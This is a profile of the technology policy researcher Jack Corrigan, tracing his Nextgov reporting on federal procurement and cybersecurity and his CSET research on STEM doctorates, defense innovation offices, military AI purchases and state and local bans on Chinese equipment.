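# Jack Corrigan: From Nextgov Reporter to Technology Policy Researcher at Georgetown's CSET

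## Education and reporting at Nextgov, 2017 to 2019

Jack Corrigan is a technology policy researcher and a non-resident fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which means he is affiliated with the center but not on its regular staff. CSET is a policy research organization within Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service. Its researchers write reports and data briefs on questions such as what the American and Chinese militaries buy, or how many international students stay in the United States after earning a science doctorate there. Before joining CSET, Corrigan was a reporter from 2017 until about the end of 2019 for Nextgov, a news site about the technology that the U.S. government buys and runs.

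Corrigan has a B.S. in journalism and a B.A. in economics from Northwestern University. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, listed both degrees in its biography of him when he testified there in 2024. Before Nextgov, he wrote for several publications around Chicago, his hometown, according to his biography at Defense One, a sister site of Nextgov that covers the military. His biographies don't include the names of those publications or the year he graduated.

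### Nextgov and the business of federal buying

Nextgov dates from 2008. When Corrigan worked there, it belonged to Government Executive Media Group, which David Bradley, the owner of Atlantic Media, had held since 1997. A biography that calls Nextgov an Atlantic Media publication is therefore correct for those years. In March 2020, Bradley sold a controlling stake in the group to the private equity firm Growth Catalyst Partners and the media executive Peter Goldstone, as GovExec announced in *Growth Catalyst Partners Acquires Significant Stake in Government Executive Media Group* (2020). The site is now called Nextgov/FCW because GovExec, its owner, bought the group of trade titles that included FCW, which began in 1987 as a print weekly on the business of federal IT.

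Nextgov is a trade publication. In the same announcement, the group said its audience included more than two million government executives and over 200 of the largest companies that sell to government. For these readers, a notice that the Pentagon wants a cloud contractor is news they may act on the same day.

One reason to cover government purchasing full time is its size. The Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General, its internal watchdog, reported in *Management Challenges at the Department of Energy* (2019) that the department spends about 90 percent of its annual budget on contracts. In September 2019, the department was managing 14,455 contracts worth more than $25 billion. Energy is the largest civilian contracting agency, so that share is on the high side, but it gives an idea of how much of the government's work private companies do.

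The other reason is that procurement, the process of buying goods and services, follows different rules in government. A private firm that wants new software can usually just buy it. A federal agency normally has to publish what it wants, take bids under detailed regulations and defend its choice if a losing bidder protests, which can take years. Procurement also determines whose equipment ends up inside government networks, so a purchasing rule is a kind of security policy even if the officials who wrote it didn't see it that way.

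Corrigan also covered other subjects early on. His older stories in the archive of Government Executive, another sister publication, are mostly about the federal workforce, including the backlog in security clearances, a Senate bill to raise buyout payments, and the more than 32,000 federal employees who responded to Hurricanes Harvey and Irma in 2017. One story about purchasing covered a contract for a $700 billion government charge card program that Citibank and U.S. Bank might run until 2031. By 2019 he was writing mainly about cybersecurity and national security.

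### Interior's Chinese drones

On October 30, 2019, the Interior Department announced that it would ground every drone in its fleet that came from China or contained Chinese parts, pending a review. Corrigan's story, published on Nextgov's sister site Defense One as *Dept. of Interior Grounds Its Chinese-Made Drones* (2019), contrasted this with the department's decision in July, less than four months earlier, to approve the purchase of drones from DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the market.

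Nextgov reported the long history behind the July decision at the time, in a story that Defense One also published as *Interior Dept. Will Buy Chinese Drones Despite Spy Concerns* (2019). When Interior first looked for commercial drones in 2015, DJI failed one of its security standards because the company could not guarantee that its drones' data would stay private. Interior instead bought hundreds of drones from the American firm 3D Robotics, which stopped making that model within weeks. Officials looked for another American supplier and concluded that U.S. drones were up to ten times less capable at the same price, or up to ten times more expensive for similar performance.

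In 2017 the Interior Department went back to DJI and worked with it on a "Government Edition". The aircraft did not connect to the department's network or the public internet, Interior staff loaded the software themselves, and operators had to download flight data by hand. After 15 months of testing, Interior approved two models, but only for flights whose data it could make public.

The Interior Department then grounded its drones and would not tell Corrigan why. Federal Times, in *Interior Department grounds drones made in China*, also found the announcement unclear about what the new threat was. Corrigan reported the warnings that were already public. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had cautioned companies in May about data on Chinese drones, the Army had banned DJI aircraft, and experts had told a Senate hearing that manufacturers like DJI were collecting intelligence on American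 infrastructure. He also reported that drones could still fly for wildfires, search and rescue, and natural disasters that threatened life or property.

This October story has the most original reporting of those he wrote that autumn, with statements to Nextgov from both Interior and DJI and material from Nextgov's July interview with Mark Bathrick, who ran Interior's aviation office. It gives DJI's share as 13 percent of a fleet of nearly 600 drones at the end of 2018. That doesn't quite fit with the July story, which gives the 3D Robotics model more than 90 percent of the fleet, though the figures may come from different dates. Either way, DJI's share was small. The worry was about the future, because Interior expected to more than triple its annual drone missions by 2025 and Bathrick planned to buy thousands of aircraft.

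Interior Secretary David Bernhardt formalized the grounding in January 2020 with an order that did not mention China. By then the fleet had reached 810 drones, according to Claims Journal's *Interior Department Grounds Chinese-Made Drones, Citing Security Fears* (2020). Bernhardt later eased the restrictions on buying drones, after a Pentagon office had begun offering agencies a set of trusted models, as FedScoop reported in *Interior resumes buying nonemergency drones, if they're Pentagon-approved*. That sequence gives some support to what Bathrick told Nextgov in July, that a ban is easy to propose for people who have no missions to fly. Corrigan would again encounter the difficulty of banning equipment without a ready substitute in his CSET research on Chinese equipment in American networks.

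### Four stories from November 2019

In Nextgov's *Supply Chain Security Requires Acquisition Reform, Security Experts Say* (2019), Corrigan reported on a conference panel whose speakers worried about little-known suppliers. The government can fairly easily avoid Huawei, the Chinese telecom company, or Kaspersky Lab, the Russian antivirus maker. But it does business with hundreds of thousands of firms, each with its own suppliers. A supplier may be a front for espionage or may simply write bad software, and purchasing officials often can't tell.

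Michele Iversen, who directed risk assessment at the Defense Department, said supply chain security was where cybersecurity had been 15 or 20 years earlier. She said her department vetted vendors for weapons systems well but gave ordinary purchases much less scrutiny. She wanted the same basic checks on everything, a closer look at vendors' own suppliers, and software bills of materials, which list the components inside a program. She also proposed keeping products of state-owned companies out of mission-critical work. John Boyens of the National Institute of Standards and Technology said better tools for tracking suppliers would appear when the government asked for them, because "industry is waiting for demand signals."

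The article reports what two officials said on a panel. Corrigan did not test their claims, and no panelist estimated what vetting every routine purchase would cost. Still, the article contains an idea that is easy to miss in coverage of bans: a warning about a supplier does little good if the official placing the order never checks who the supplier is.

An agency can also neglect equipment it has already bought. On November 25 Corrigan reported on the yearly audit of the Energy Department's cybersecurity, which the inspector general had sent to the secretary six days earlier. *The Department of Energy's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2019) covered unclassified systems at 28 sites, including some under the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons stockpile.

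According to the version of the story that ran in Defense One as *Energy Dept. Has Thousands of 'Critical' Cyber Security Gaps, Auditors Say* (2019), eleven sites were running software that its makers no longer supported, so newly found flaws were not being fixed. Nine sites had failed to install important security patches. Auditors tested roughly 1,850 workstations and found that more than half lacked patches that were at least 30 days old, in breach of federal policy. Nearly half of the servers they tested were missing critical or high-risk patches. One site, which the auditors would not name, had more than 10,500 serious unpatched vulnerabilities.

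Energy had dealt with 21 of the 25 recommendations from the year before. The auditors then found dozens of new weaknesses, mostly of the same types, and made 54 new recommendations, all of which the department accepted. Corrigan was right to build his story around this pattern. The department was fixing the weaknesses that auditors pointed out but not the policies that kept producing them, so a high rate of closed recommendations was weak evidence that its systems were getting safer.

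Two days later he reported on a proposal for finding such holes sooner. Security researchers outside government often find flaws in federal websites, but reporting one could put them in a legal gray area, since they may have had to probe the system to find it. On November 27 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, posted a draft order to address this. The order was a binding operational directive, which federal law, as quoted in CISA's official notice, defines as "a compulsory direction to an agency".

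In Nextgov's *CISA Wants a Vulnerability Disclosure Program At Every Agency* (2019), Corrigan described an order that CISA had proposed for every civilian agency. Each agency would have six months to set up a web-based system for receiving vulnerability reports and to publish a policy saying which systems researchers could examine and how. The policy would automatically cover any system launched after the order and, within two years, everything the agency had on the internet. Agencies would also have to report the vulnerabilities and statistics about the program to CISA.

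CISA's Jeanette Manfra called a single policy for the whole government a good goal but an unrealistic starting place for most agencies. CISA took comments until December 27, received more than 200 recommendations and issued the final directive in September 2020, according to ASIS International in *OMB Instructs U.S. Agencies To Implement VDPs*.

The last of the four is closest to pure procurement news. The Pentagon created its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2018 to build AI tools for the military. In Nextgov's *The Pentagon's AI Center Needs a Cloud Integrator* (2019), Corrigan reported that the Defense Information Systems Agency, the Pentagon's IT provider, was looking for companies to set up the center's development platform across several clouds. An integrator is a contractor that makes different vendors' products work as one system. Federal Times also covered the search in *The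 Pentagon's AI lead needs a cloud integrator* (2019), which dates the two notices to November 22.

The story is short, dry and typical of its genre. Companies had until December 6 to express interest, and a meeting for possible vendors would follow in early January. The formal request for proposals was due in the second quarter of 2020, and the award by the end of the fiscal year. Corrigan also pointed out that the center planned to rely heavily on JEDI, a $10 billion cloud contract that new bid protests could delay. The Pentagon had awarded JEDI to Microsoft in October after months of lawsuits. The integrator award came in 2020, when the center, writing as JAIC, estimated its value at $106 million over four years.

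### Republication, departure and a book

Defense One regularly ran Corrigan's Nextgov stories, often under new headlines, so many readers would have seen them there instead. His story on the Energy audit is titled "Auditors Uncover Tens of Thousands of Critical Security Gaps At Energy Facilities" in his Nextgov archive, but the Defense One headline had "Thousands" in place of "Tens of Thousands." Counting his articles by headline will therefore count some of them twice.

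The newest item in Corrigan's Nextgov archive is a roundup of odd government research projects from 2019. No biography gives his departure date, so the end of that year is only an approximation.

At some point before joining CSET, Corrigan also helped with a book. According to a GovExec speaker biography, he provided research and writing assistance for a book about how American companies have gained power and how that has affected the social contract, roughly what citizens, companies and the state owe one another. CSET says only that he collaborated on a book about "recent trends in the U.S. political economy." Neither organization names the title or the author.

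## First CSET research: technical talent, defense purchasing and innovation, 2021 to 2024

Corrigan was a research analyst at CSET by July 2021, when the center published the oldest paper on its list of his work. He may have arrived a few months earlier, since that paper uses data CSET analyzed in April. He therefore joined CSET at most about a year and a half after his last Nextgov stories.

### Pentagon innovation offices

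*Ending Innovation Tourism* (Flagg and Corrigan, 2021) was about how the Pentagon buys technology, a problem Corrigan had seen from the outside as a reporter. Over the previous decade, the Pentagon had opened a series of offices to work with commercial tech companies. The best known is the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which started in Silicon Valley in 2015. By March 2021, MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, listed 28 such organizations. Flagg and Corrigan argued that these offices had delivered dozens of one-off tools but had hardly changed the ships, planes and other major systems the military mostly fights with.

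Flagg and Corrigan blamed the Pentagon's structure. Innovation offices spend research money and answer to research officials. The program managers who run major purchases have their own budgets and superiors, and they don't have to use what an innovation office finds. The Defense Innovation Unit can pay a startup to build a prototype, but it can't commit to the large orders that would make defense work a sustainable business. They compared innovation offices to tourists who spend a little in each shop and move on.

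DIU's funding was also small, at $66.9 million in fiscal year 2021, less than 0.03 percent of the Pentagon's budget for research and procurement. From 2016 to 2020, five large contractors received about a third of the $1.86 trillion that the Pentagon paid its vendors.

Flagg and Corrigan did not think a bigger budget for DIU would solve this. Their most concrete proposal was to make program managers use the innovation offices' market knowledge when writing contract requirements, or explain in writing why they had not. The offices would have to share that knowledge in a common database, and cooperation would count toward promotion for both groups. They also wanted clearer goals, a single entry point for new vendors, and consortia or prize contests where small companies could work with big contractors without fearing for their intellectual property.

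The paper's account of the problem is more convincing than its proposed solution. Flagg and Corrigan acknowledged in a note that officials already have to do market research before certain purchases. A written justification could easily become another form to fill in. Tying it to promotions would help, but others had pushed for such incentives before without success. The evidence on results is also limited, because the offices disclosed little about what they had developed and who had bought it. Nextgov covered the paper, according to CSET.

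### Counting doctorates

Corrigan's next papers were about the supply of technical experts. He was the second author of *China is Fast Outpacing U.S. STEM PhD Growth* (2021), after Remco Zwetsloot and followed by Emily Weinstein, Dahlia Peterson, Diana Gehlhaus and Ryan Fedasiuk. The paper compares the number of doctorates that American and Chinese universities awarded in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), including the health sciences. In 2000, American universities awarded twice as many as Chinese universities. China was ahead by 2007, and in 2019 it led by 49,498 to 33,759.

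The paper's best-known figure is its projection that Chinese universities would produce about 77,000 STEM doctoral graduates in 2025. In recent years, for every 100 students who entered a Chinese STEM doctoral program, about 93 people graduated six years later. Zwetsloot and colleagues applied that ratio to the 83,134 students who entered in 2019. The United States publishes no equivalent entry figures, so for American universities they assumed that the number of graduates would grow by 2.85 percent a year, in line with recent enrollment. That gave about 40,000 graduates in 2025, or roughly 23,000 without international students.

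How far China is ahead depends on what counts as STEM. If the count includes the social sciences and leaves out health, the United States still led in 2019, by 43,398 to 41,890, although the same projection has China well ahead by 2025. The count also doesn't measure the graduates' quality. Zwetsloot and colleagues pointed out that a little under half of China's doctoral graduates came from its 42 most elite universities, which is reassuring, but where they studied doesn't show what they can do. Some studies suggest that most Chinese PhD graduates take jobs with little or no research. In the United States, too, fewer than half of PhD holders do research and development work.

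Newer figures support the direction of the forecast. Voronoi's *China is Now Churning Out More PhD STEM Grads Than the U.S*, a chart based on official data, shows that China awarded over 50,000 STEM doctorates in 2022, where Zwetsloot and colleagues had projected 55,396. The two probably count different fields, since Voronoi's 2022 total is more than double its own figure for 2007 but not more than double CSET's. ITIF's *America's Innovation Future Is at Risk Without STEM Growth* (2025) also indicates that Chinese doctorates are growing faster than American ones. Neither source tests the steepest part of the projection, an increase of almost 22,000 graduates between 2022 and 2025.

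### Who stays in the United States

International students earned about 42 percent of American STEM doctorates in the 2010s, so it matters whether they stay. Corrigan was the lead author of a paper on that question, *The Long-Term Stay Rates of International STEM PhD Graduates* (Corrigan, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2022), which used a National Science Foundation survey of 124,580 people with American doctorates. It found that about 77 percent of the roughly 178,000 international students who earned STEM doctorates between 2000 and 2015 still lived in the United States in February 2017. The rate was 90 percent for Chinese graduates, 87 percent for Indian graduates and 66 percent for graduates from other countries.

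Some policymakers wanted to restrict visas for Chinese STEM students, arguing that too many went home and worked against American interests. Corrigan told Axios (2022) that the data did not support the idea that many PhD students leave, but added, "We still need to be wary of specific ties." That caution matters because ten percent of 55,000 Chinese graduates is more than 5,000 people, and a stay rate can't show what any of them work on.

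The survey is also a snapshot from early 2017, when everyone in the green card backlog had applied in 2010 or later, so the data could not yet show the backlog's full effect on who stays. Applicants from any one country can receive at most 7 percent of the annual total of green cards, and one study projected that Indians who applied in 2020 would wait more than 80 years. Corrigan and colleagues had started with the 2019 survey, which gave nearly the same overall rate, but switched to the 2017 survey after the foundation warned that too few people abroad had answered the later one.

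*A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) took a different approach, linking STEM dissertations from 1980 to 2019 to the graduates' later publications and using the affiliations listed there to see who had moved abroad. About 10 percent had left within five years and 25 percent within 15. These rates cover all graduates who kept publishing, including Americans, and Shvadron and colleagues consider them consistent with Corrigan's results.

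The 77 percent figure may be a little high. They also report that the 15-year rate is about half the foreign share of graduates. If nearly all the leavers were foreign, about half of the foreign scientists would have left within 15 years. Corrigan and colleagues found that only 27 percent of the 2000 to 2003 graduates had left by 2017. Some of the leavers were certainly American, and active scientists may move more than people in industry. But graduates abroad are also harder to survey, which could have inflated the 77 percent figure.

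This does not apply to students with lower degrees. Connor O'Brien (2024) found that three-quarters of international PhD graduates stay long-term, compared with only half of master's graduates and fewer than one in five bachelor's graduates.

### Professors and defense workers

Corrigan also co-wrote CSET's *AI Faculty Shortages* (2022), on whether universities have enough teachers for the students who want to study AI. Demand for AI courses is hard to measure, so the researchers used demand for computer science instead, Inside Higher Ed reported. Computer science enrollment had grown rapidly over the previous decade, and faculty hiring had not kept up. Corrigan said universities were responding by capping popular classes and tightening admission to computer science programs.

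The researchers found that universities generally succeed when they try to hire AI faculty, Inside Higher Ed reported, contrary to the usual explanation that tech companies lure professors away. More computer science PhDs wanted academic jobs, but universities had not created enough positions. CSET concluded that universities could close the gap by adding positions, if their budgets allowed it. It warned that badly aimed policies could make the shortage worse, since research funding, for example, might draw professors away from teaching. Because the study uses computer science as a stand-in for AI, it can't show how large the shortage is in AI itself.

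The Pentagon competes for many of the same graduates. In *The Race for U.S. Technical Talent*, Gehlhaus, Ryseff and Corrigan (2023) used LinkedIn data to track how tech workers move between industries and cities, focusing on the Pentagon, its contractors and the Big Tech companies. They concluded that the Pentagon's recruiting strategies may not fit how this labor market works, according to CSET, and recommended looking for ways to integrate the defense community more closely with the wider technical workforce. LinkedIn is a reasonable source for this, but it includes only what people choose to post, and people in classified jobs may post little.

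### What two militaries bought in 2020

The 2023 data brief *U.S. and Chinese Military AI Purchases* combines Corrigan's interests in defense purchasing and in comparisons with China. It compares contracts of the U.S. military with those of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Corrigan was the third of seven authors, after lead author Margarita Konaev and Ryan Fedasiuk and before Ellen Lu, Alex Stephenson, Helen Toner and Rebecca Gelles. Contracts are useful evidence because they show what a military was willing to pay for, while speeches and strategy documents may only show what it wants others to believe.

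The team started from procurement records that the two militaries published between April and November 2020. They looked for purchases of AI equipment, services and research, and sorted them by intended use. CSET lists seven categories:

- intelligent and autonomous vehicles
- intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, meaning the collection and analysis of information about an adversary
- predictive maintenance and logistics, such as software that estimates when a part will fail
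- information and electronic warfare
- simulation and training
- command and control, the systems through which commanders direct their forces
- automatic target recognition

The resulting dataset had 300 American contracts and 119 Chinese ones.

Sorting by use makes sense for defense planners, but the categories overlap. A drone that picks out tanks with its camera could reasonably go under vehicles, surveillance or target recognition. Many records did not fit neatly into any category. The cloud platform for the Pentagon's AI center, which Corrigan had covered at Nextgov, would be hard to place because its tools could serve any of these uses.

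Konaev and colleagues found that the two militaries were giving similar attention to similar applications, above all autonomous vehicles and surveillance. Neither seemed to have bought much AI for command and control, though the team cautioned that this could result from their data and method. That caution seems right, since militaries have especially strong reason to keep command systems out of public notices.

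A few giant firms dominate defense contracting in both countries, but the 300 American AI contracts went to 249 vendors, most of them small, specialized defense companies. Only eight vendors won three or more. In China, 102 vendors shared the 119 contracts. Universities had 14 percent of the Chinese contracts and 3 percent of the American ones, but these are small numbers, roughly 17 contracts and nine.

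This fits well with what Flagg and Corrigan had argued two years earlier. If the Pentagon were awarding many modest contracts and rarely following them with big ones, one would expect a market with hundreds of small suppliers and few repeat winners. But the confirmation is weak, because eight months is a short time to win a second contract, and counting contracts gives a small study the same weight as a major order.

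For the same reason, the 300 and 119 can't show who spends more on AI. An earlier CSET report on Chinese records from 2020 analyzed 343 AI equipment contracts, nearly three times as many as the later brief, so the totals depend heavily on how researchers select the records. The Record reported that the earlier team put Chinese military spending on AI at $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion a year, about the same as American spending, and that many of the PLA's AI purchases are probably classified. The Pentagon has secret programs too, and no one outside the two governments knows whether they keep similar shares of their AI work secret, so the two militaries could have quite different arsenals even if their public purchases are similar.

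The records also come from the first year of the pandemic, which disrupted supply chains, and they were almost three years old when the brief appeared. CSET has since studied 2,857 Chinese award notices from 2023 and 2024, in which 1,560 organizations won at least one AI-related contract and 338 won two or more. The supplier base still looks broad over two years, but repeat winners are easier to identify. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined thousands of PLA requests for proposals from the same two years, on AI for command, communications, surveillance and targeting. These requests are evidence of what the PLA wanted, not what it bought, but they make the near absence of command systems in 2020 seem even less likely to reflect a lasting difference in priorities. The 2023 brief is best read as a record of what each military was openly buying in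 2020.

### "The Policy Playbook"

In June 2023 Corrigan, Flagg and Dewey Murdick, CSET's executive director, published a more general paper, *The Policy Playbook*. It sets out three goals for technology and national security policy: driving innovation, slowing adversaries' progress, and making sure new technology is safe and consistent with democratic values. Agencies tend to work on one goal with the tools they know, and can undermine each other.

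One of the paper's examples is the "internet of things", the cameras, appliances and other everyday devices that connect to a network. Governments let these spread with few security requirements, which helped innovation and gave consumers cheap, convenient products. Many of the devices still fail to meet basic security standards, and attackers have used them to build networks of hijacked machines such as the Mirai botnet. In 2022 the United States and other countries proposed safety labels, but insecure devices were already widespread. Favoring innovation had reduced safety. It had also given adversaries more ways to break in, which arguably undermined efforts to counter them.

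The paper then describes 15 policy tools, from immigration to antitrust. Procurement is one of the few that serve all three goals, since the government can use contracts to encourage new products, set safety requirements, or shut out foreign suppliers, as Corrigan had discussed in "Banned in D.C." (2022). It's difficult to disagree with much of this, but the framework offers little help with hard choices. An official who accepts that safety and innovation conflict still won't know how secure a $30 camera should be. Corrigan, Flagg and Murdick conceded that good strategy would take more than frameworks, including closer study of how the tools affect one another.

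### Patents from federally funded research

Corrigan also worked on a brief about patents from federally funded research, known as Bayh-Dole patents after the 1980 law that lets universities and companies own what they invent with federal money. CSET describes them as a small proportion of all U.S. patents. The law also gives the government "march-in rights", which let the funding agency make an owner license a patent to others if the owner isn't doing enough to bring the invention into use, or if public health or safety requires it.

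The Biden administration drafted guidance on when agencies should use march-in rights, which set off a political and legal dispute. In April 2025, when no agency had ever used these rights, Corrigan and Vikram Venkatram wrote about the issue in The National Interest, under the headline "Trump Should Not Abandon March-In Rights".

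## Chinese equipment in American networks, 2022 to 2024

In October 2022 CSET published *Banned in D.C.* (Corrigan, Fontanez and Kratsios, 2022), a study of Chinese technology that state and local governments were still buying after Congress had told federal agencies to stop. The study covered purchases from five companies that Congress had named in August 2018, in Section 889 of the 2019 defense authorization act. Huawei and ZTE make telecom equipment and phones, Hikvision and Dahua make security cameras, and Hytera makes two-way radios.

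Sergio Fontanez was a lawyer at Holland & Knight. Michael Kratsios was a managing director at Scale AI and had been the U.S. chief technology officer in the first Trump administration. He became director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in 2025. Most of the federal rules the report assesses date from the first Trump administration, which may be partly why it criticizes how agencies carried them out more than the idea behind them.

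### What the purchase records showed

The data came from GovSpend, a company that collects public purchasing records. Corrigan and his co-authors searched its database for the five company names and found 10,028 line items. They reviewed these by hand and removed 2,170, mostly accessories such as camera mounts and phone cases that Section 889 doesn't cover. Grouping the rest by buyer and order number left 5,680 purchase orders from 1,681 state and local entities between 2015 and 2021, worth about $45.2 million. Every state except Vermont had at least one buyer.

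More than half of the buyers were public schools or school districts, and about half of all buyers appeared only once. One public university in Michigan spent $15.1 million on Huawei network equipment and support, a third of the total. Excluding that university, the average buyer spent about $18,000 over seven years.

Corrigan and colleagues argued that the number of networks matters more than the money, because a hacker can use one cheap device to reach everything connected to it. This is a fair point about routers and networked cameras, but the count also includes phones, handheld radios and projectors, and the records don't show which of these ever connected to anything important.

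Corrigan called the count of 1,681 buyers "a lowball estimate" in Nextgov's *Public entities in nearly every state use federally banned foreign tech*. GovSpend doesn't cover every local government, and its records follow no standard format and sometimes omit or misstate details of purchases. Agencies that know more about security may also disclose less about their networks. The search probably missed some purchases too, because Dahua cameras also sell under dozens of other brands, including Lorex, its subsidiary at the time, and a search for "Dahua" won't find records that list only "Lorex". On the other hand, the figure includes buyers whether or not they still used the equipment, and some phones from 2015 were surely out of use by 2022.

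Nearly all these purchases were legal. Section 889 applies to federal agencies and their contractors, and to state and local governments only when they spend federal grants or loans. Only Florida, Georgia, Louisiana, Texas and Vermont had their own restrictions, as Axios also reported in *Governments bought Chinese telecom gear despite warnings* (2022). The laws in Georgia and Texas targeted the seller instead of the product. A Texas agency could not buy a camera for critical infrastructure from Hikvision, but it could buy the same camera from a local dealer. Since most purchases in the data went through dealers, such laws would have stopped few of them.

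Purchases fell from 1,139 in 2018 to 632 in 2021. The federal ban may have contributed by making buyers nervous or cutting off grant money, but the pandemic also disrupted purchasing, and the data can't show how much each mattered. Vermont had no recorded purchases after its 2019 ban, but it had none in the four years before the ban either, so its record is weak evidence that the ban worked.

Corrigan and his co-authors wanted states to copy the federal lists of banned products instead of writing their own. He repeated that advice in a webinar that Route Fifty covered in *States should follow feds in Chinese tech bans* (2023). He and Kratsios also argued for a unified national approach in a Foreign Policy opinion piece, *U.S. State and Local Governments Still Buy Banned Chinese Tech* (2022).

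The report also recommended that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) stop approving new devices from the listed companies. CSET notified the FCC of the report in late October, according to CSET's *Report urges states local governments follow federal rules on prohibited equipment purchases*, and the FCC voted for such a ban in November. But a 2021 law already required the commission to vote on the matter, so the vote would have happened without the report.

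### Who has to follow which rule

On February 1, 2024, Corrigan testified before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Corrigan (2024), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, used "procurement bans" as a broad term for rules that restrict technology on national security grounds. The technology in question is ICTS, short for information and communications technology and services, which covers everything from cell tower equipment to software. The main federal rules bind different people:

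| Rule | Who must follow it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Section 889 (2018) | Federal agencies and their contractors | Bars equipment and services from the five companies, and bars agencies from funding such purchases with grants or loans |
| Orders under the SECURE Technology Act (2018) | Federal agencies, and contractors through their contracts | Can exclude a supplier from future purchases or require agencies to remove its products |
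| Commerce Department's ICTS rule (2019) | Any person, business or government under U.S. jurisdiction | Lets Commerce block risky transactions involving "foreign adversaries" such as China and Russia |
| FCC funding rule (2020) | Organizations that receive FCC money | Bars purchases from companies on the FCC's "covered list" |
| FCC equipment ban (2022) | Anyone importing or selling the equipment | Stops approval of new models from the five companies |

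The Federal Acquisition Security Council (FASC), an interagency body, recommends orders under the SECURE Technology Act. The secretaries of defense and homeland security and the director of national intelligence decide whether to issue them.

Under Section 889, a contractor can lose federal business for having a Huawei router in its own office, even if the router has nothing to do with its government work. Yet the law lets agencies keep equipment they bought before it took effect. Only Congress can remove a manufacturer from the law's list.

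The ICTS rule is far broader, and Commerce could use it to stop a city or a school from buying a camera. In 2022 the department had 16 positions for this work and estimated that up to 4.5 million American entities imported technology the rule might cover. If each applied for one license a year, officials would have to process about 87,000 applications a week. Corrigan and his co-authors therefore preferred a published list of banned products, similar to a sanctions list, over case-by-case licenses. When he testified, neither the FASC nor Commerce had issued any orders.

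### A military base and a rural school

Corrigan divided the dangers of Chinese equipment into cybersecurity risks and economic risks. The cybersecurity risk is that someone could use the equipment to spy on or disrupt a network. In 2019, China was accused of spying on the African Union's headquarters through Huawei equipment. The FBI found that Huawei equipment near American bases could capture or disrupt restricted military communications, though investigators disclosed no evidence that this had happened.

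Researchers have also found security flaws in Chinese products, but it is often unclear whether these are deliberate backdoors or ordinary bugs. Chinese hackers can also get into American systems without Chinese equipment. In 2023 they used a flaw in Microsoft's email software to read accounts at the State and Commerce departments.

The economic risk exists even without hacking. Chinese industrial policy has helped companies such as Hikvision sell at low prices. Buyers come to depend on these companies, and competitors can't sell enough to lower their own prices. Corrigan pointed out that American rules dealt almost entirely with the cybersecurity risk.

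That risk depends on where the equipment is. Corrigan compared a compromised device on a military base with the same device at an elementary school in rural Illinois. On the base, an intruder might reach information that matters in a war, while the school has much less that a foreign government would want.

In 2022 a basic Hikvision dome camera sold for about $90, while similar cameras from Canadian, Japanese and South Korean companies cost more than twice as much. The Pentagon can afford the difference, but a poor school district might have to choose between a Hikvision camera on the playground and no camera at all. A ban could therefore make the children less safe for a very small gain in national security.

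In 2024, Corrigan said that for some organizations the costs of a ban on Chinese equipment probably outweigh the benefits. This was a change of emphasis from "Banned in D.C.", which called removing such equipment from state and local networks "a national security imperative". That report already accepted that a power station needs more protection than a university quad, but it did not go as far as Corrigan later did.

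The later position is better, though the comparison treats each device separately. A school camera is as useful as any other for the botnets that "The Policy Playbook" described. But American and Korean cameras can end up in a botnet too, so this is an argument for basic security standards on all cheap devices.

Corrigan made four recommendations:

1. Rely mainly on FASC orders and the ICTS rule, because officials can aim them at particular uses and update them, and publish all the orders in one searchable list.
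2. Fully fund "rip and replace", the FCC program that pays small telecom companies to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment and buy substitutes.
3. Aim bans and replacement money at the sectors, networks and uses where a breach would do the most damage to national security.
4. Collect data on how well the bans work.

The rip-and-replace program had about $1.9 billion in funding, and Corrigan put its shortfall at roughly $3.1 billion. The shortfall would grow if the program also covered Hikvision, Dahua and other companies.

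### The case for broader bans

Nazak Nikakhtar, a trade lawyer and former senior Commerce official, disagreed most strongly. In the hearing transcript, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), she told the commissioners that Chinese companies find a way around every carefully drawn rule. She wanted blanket bans on Chinese components and software in whole sectors, phased in to give companies time to adjust. She argued that businesses also complain about environmental rules but then comply with them.

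Her written statement gives the best reason for such breadth. Quectel, a Chinese company, makes small modules that connect other companies' products to the internet, and millions of them are in American devices and telecom networks, according to Nikakhtar (2024), in *Testimony Before the United States-China Economic and Security Review Commission*. A ban on five brands does nothing about a Quectel module inside another company's product. But she assumes the worst rather often, and sometimes treats Beijing's legal power to compel companies to help the state as proof that it was using that power.

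Commissioner Aaron Friedberg asked why the government had hardly used its existing laws. Corrigan said the legal work was difficult. The Russian antivirus company Kaspersky had sued over an earlier federal ban and kept it in litigation for years, so Commerce wanted procedures that would survive a court challenge. Nikakhtar said officials were stalling because no one wanted to be blamed for economic harm. Both explanations could be true, but caution alone is a weak excuse for the delay, because Commerce had been working on the rule since 2019.

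Friedberg also asked whether the real obstacle was a lack of other suppliers. Corrigan agreed that this was "a huge part of the problem" and said he had found no cameras comparable to Hikvision's and Dahua's in the same price range. Nikakhtar replied that alternatives will not appear while cheap Chinese products fill the market.

This is the most serious problem for Corrigan's position, because he describes the economic risk much as she does. If schools and small towns are allowed to keep buying Hikvision cameras, Hikvision keeps the customers who care most about price. Targeted bans make sense against spying, but they do little to reduce dependence. Subsidies for other suppliers might reduce it, and his second recommendation is a step toward this, since it suggests that replacement programs could later help poorer buyers with higher prices.

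Commissioner Randall Schriver asked which sectors Corrigan considered critical. Corrigan suggested starting with the 16 that the Department of Homeland Security lists as critical infrastructure, and left the details to regulators. The answer was weak because the department's list covers much of the economy, including food, commercial buildings and government facilities. Schools count as government facilities, so the rural school in Corrigan's own example is in a critical sector. To spare the school, regulators would have to look at how a buyer uses a device and what the device connects to, which is harder to write into a rule.

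Corrigan also told Schriver that local officials often spend their small security budgets on immediate threats such as ransomware, and that strong passwords and two-factor authentication would reduce the risk at much lower cost. Ivan Tsarynny, the third witness and head of the security company Feroot, gave another reason not to expect too much from equipment bans. He testified that tracking code on ordinary websites can send data to TikTok even about people who have never used the app.

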